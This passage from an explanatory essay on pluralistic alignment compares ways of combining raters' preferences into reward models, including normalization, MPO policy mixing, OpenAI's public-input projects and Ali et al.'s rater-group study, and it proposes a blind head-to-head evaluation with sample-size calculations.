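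Dividing Q by its spread can also hide how dangerous a bad answer is. In the tablets example, A's accuracy score of −3 becomes −1.40. If the specialist scored A at −30 because it could kill someone, the result would be −1.41. With three attempts, one bad answer can never score much lower than that, however dangerous it is. A developer who uses this method for medical advice would need a floor outside the formula.

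Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on ETAPP, a public benchmark for personal assistants. The table shows scores out of 5 for a 4-billion-parameter model when they removed parts of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Personalization | Proactivity | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and personal | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 |
| Quality only | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 |
| Personal only | 3.77 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
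| Both, without the user's own baseline | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 |

The agent trained on both rewards did best on every measure. But the agent trained only on the personal reward was hardly better at personalization than the one trained only on the quality reward. One would expect a larger gap if the two rewards measured clearly different things, so the benefit of using both may come partly from combining two noisy judgments of the same thing.

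In a blind test, 15 human experts scored how this system and three others, including GPT-4o, responded to 20 tasks. They gave this system the highest average score, and its lead was largest on relevance to the user. The experts weren't the users, and they scored relevance and readability, not accuracy. The system also had a memory of useful skills, so the test doesn't show how much of its lead came from splitting the reward.

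### Changing the setting after training

A developer who trains one policy on a combined reward has to train again to change the weights. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this by training a separate policy π_k on each preference and mixing the policies afterwards:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · … , with weights λ that sum to 1.

This works because each policy is proportional to π₀ · exp( r_k / β ). Raising each policy to the power λ_k and multiplying the results gives π₀ · exp( (λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …) / β ), which is the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards. All the policies must share the same starting model and β.

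In the tablets example, mixing the ordinary raters' policy with the specialist's at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly the average-reward policy, which writes A 59.4% of the time. Reversing the weights cuts that to 1.1% without further training. The developer could also change the weights from one question to the next, using the specialist's policy for medical questions and a policy for users with similar tastes for questions of style. For a real language model, mixing the probabilities of each next word gives only an approximate result, because it isn't the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

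Wang and colleagues mainly use the method for maximin, and choose the weights with an algorithm that needs no reinforcement learning. Before comparing rewards, they subtract β · log E[exp(r/β)] from each one, where the average is over the starting model's responses. A constant added to all of a group's rewards then cancels out, as it does with gains and shortfalls. In the tablets example, this version gives the ordinary raters a weight of 59%, and the resulting policy writes A 22% of the time, compared with 13.6% under maximin with the original rewards. The result still depends on the scale of each group's rewards.

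They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model and three preferences: helpful, harmless and humorous answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of wins, leaving out ties, at β = 0.5.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups, which averages the models' parameters | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
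| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

At β = 0.1, MPO also had the highest minimum, but it was only 46.3%, so the mixed policy was less helpful than the model it started from. The three preferences were for qualities of an answer and did not represent the tastes of different raters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough memory to hold every policy, which makes a separate policy for each user impractical.

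### What OpenAI has published about whose views count

Companies could already be using split designs without outsiders knowing. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with rankings by a language model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and the disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

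OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, and deferred or rejected others after internal review. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI could overrule it. OpenAI also said that public input should shape the default behaviour and the limits of personalisation, and that users could then customise their chatbots, which is broadly similar to the split design.

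*Collective alignment* describes how public input changes the written rules, but not whose ratings OpenAI's reward models follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an internal "north star", which doesn't answer that question either. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that did the ranking, so raters may also affect how the written rules apply.

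Written rules are another way to let the public decide. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered principles from the public through an online platform and fine-tuned a language model to follow them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, had participants write and rate criteria for answers to contested prompts. Criteria for the same prompt could conflict. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context.

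Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the response that scored higher on either list in a little over 60% of comparisons. The shorter list ordered pairs of responses the same way as the crowd's average ranking 76% of the time. Criteria that predict the crowd's ranking fairly well can therefore predict one person's choice poorly, which matters if the developer wants to serve each user.

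### A head-to-head test

To compare rater settings, a developer would train one policy for each: a specialist, the average, a panel, maximin, the user's own reward and the split design. All six would use the same rater-conditioned reward model, starting model, prompts and amount of compute. For the split design, the reward model could treat "the specialist, judging accuracy only" as an additional rater.

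The developer should adjust β for each policy until all the policies have the same KL divergence from the starting model. Using the same β for every policy would be unfair, because a setting with larger rewards would move its policy further from the starting model.

New raters would then compare pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They would have time and tools, and the right judge would depend on the prompt:

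| Type of prompt | Who compares the answers | What they have | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | People trained in the subject | Sources and a checked answer | Win rate and errors |
| Safety | People who know the hazard | Records of what happened in similar cases | Win rate and dangerous answers |
| Taste | The user who wrote the prompt | Time to use the answer | Win rate |
| Contested values | A representative sample | The best objections to each answer | How each group divides |
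| Mixed, such as the tablets question | A specialist and the user, separately | Sources for both | Both win rates |

The mixed prompts matter because the split design is most likely to fail on them. A test with only clear-cut prompts would overstate how well the design works.

About 200 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%. To detect the difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

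n = ( 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.6 × 0.4) )² / 0.1² ≈ 194.

Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 comparisons. Careless judging also raises the number needed. If, one time in five, raters picked the answer they would reject on reflection, a true 60% preference would appear as 56%, and the test would need about 540 comparisons.

Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, which is why Hitzig and colleagues grouped each rater's answers when they calculated their margins of error. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, a test that would need 194 independent comparisons needs about 560.

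Comparing five policies with the average-reward policy on five types of prompt requires 25 tests. With a 5% threshold, one or two would probably look significant even if all the policies were equally good. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number of comparisons needed to about 384 per test, or 9,600 in all. At 20 minutes each, these would take 3,200 hours, before allowing for correlated verdicts. This is expensive, but feasible for a large company.

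Win rates also don't reveal rare but dangerous answers. A policy could win most comparisons on safety prompts while telling 3% of people to stop their medication. Distinguishing it from one that does so 1% of the time would take about 770 answers from each policy.

### Comparisons that come near it

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, and repeated each experiment with seven base models. On scales from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The choice of raters can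 therefore affect what a model writes, though these effects are small.

The method of combining ratings mattered more. Compared with no fine-tuning, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and using only responses on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards the roughly 85% of responses on which raters disagreed. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one label per response.

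Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Its scores agreed with expert judgments 85% of the time, but it applied one standard of toxicity to models trained on ratings from groups that disagreed about it. A model trained on men's ratings could serve those men well and still get a worse score. The study also didn't use a rater-conditioned reward model or have people compare the models' answers blind.

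Other experiments supply some of the missing parts. Chakraborty and colleagues compared maximin with a single reward, but used GPT-4 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used human experts and hid which system wrote each response, but their systems differed in much more than the reward. Hitzig and colleagues had nearly a thousand people rank answers to contested prompts, but the answers were a language model's rewrites rather than outputs of policies trained under different rater settings. Liang and colleagues gave shoppers the kind of check that the factual part of the test needs, but trained both chatbots on simulated ratings.
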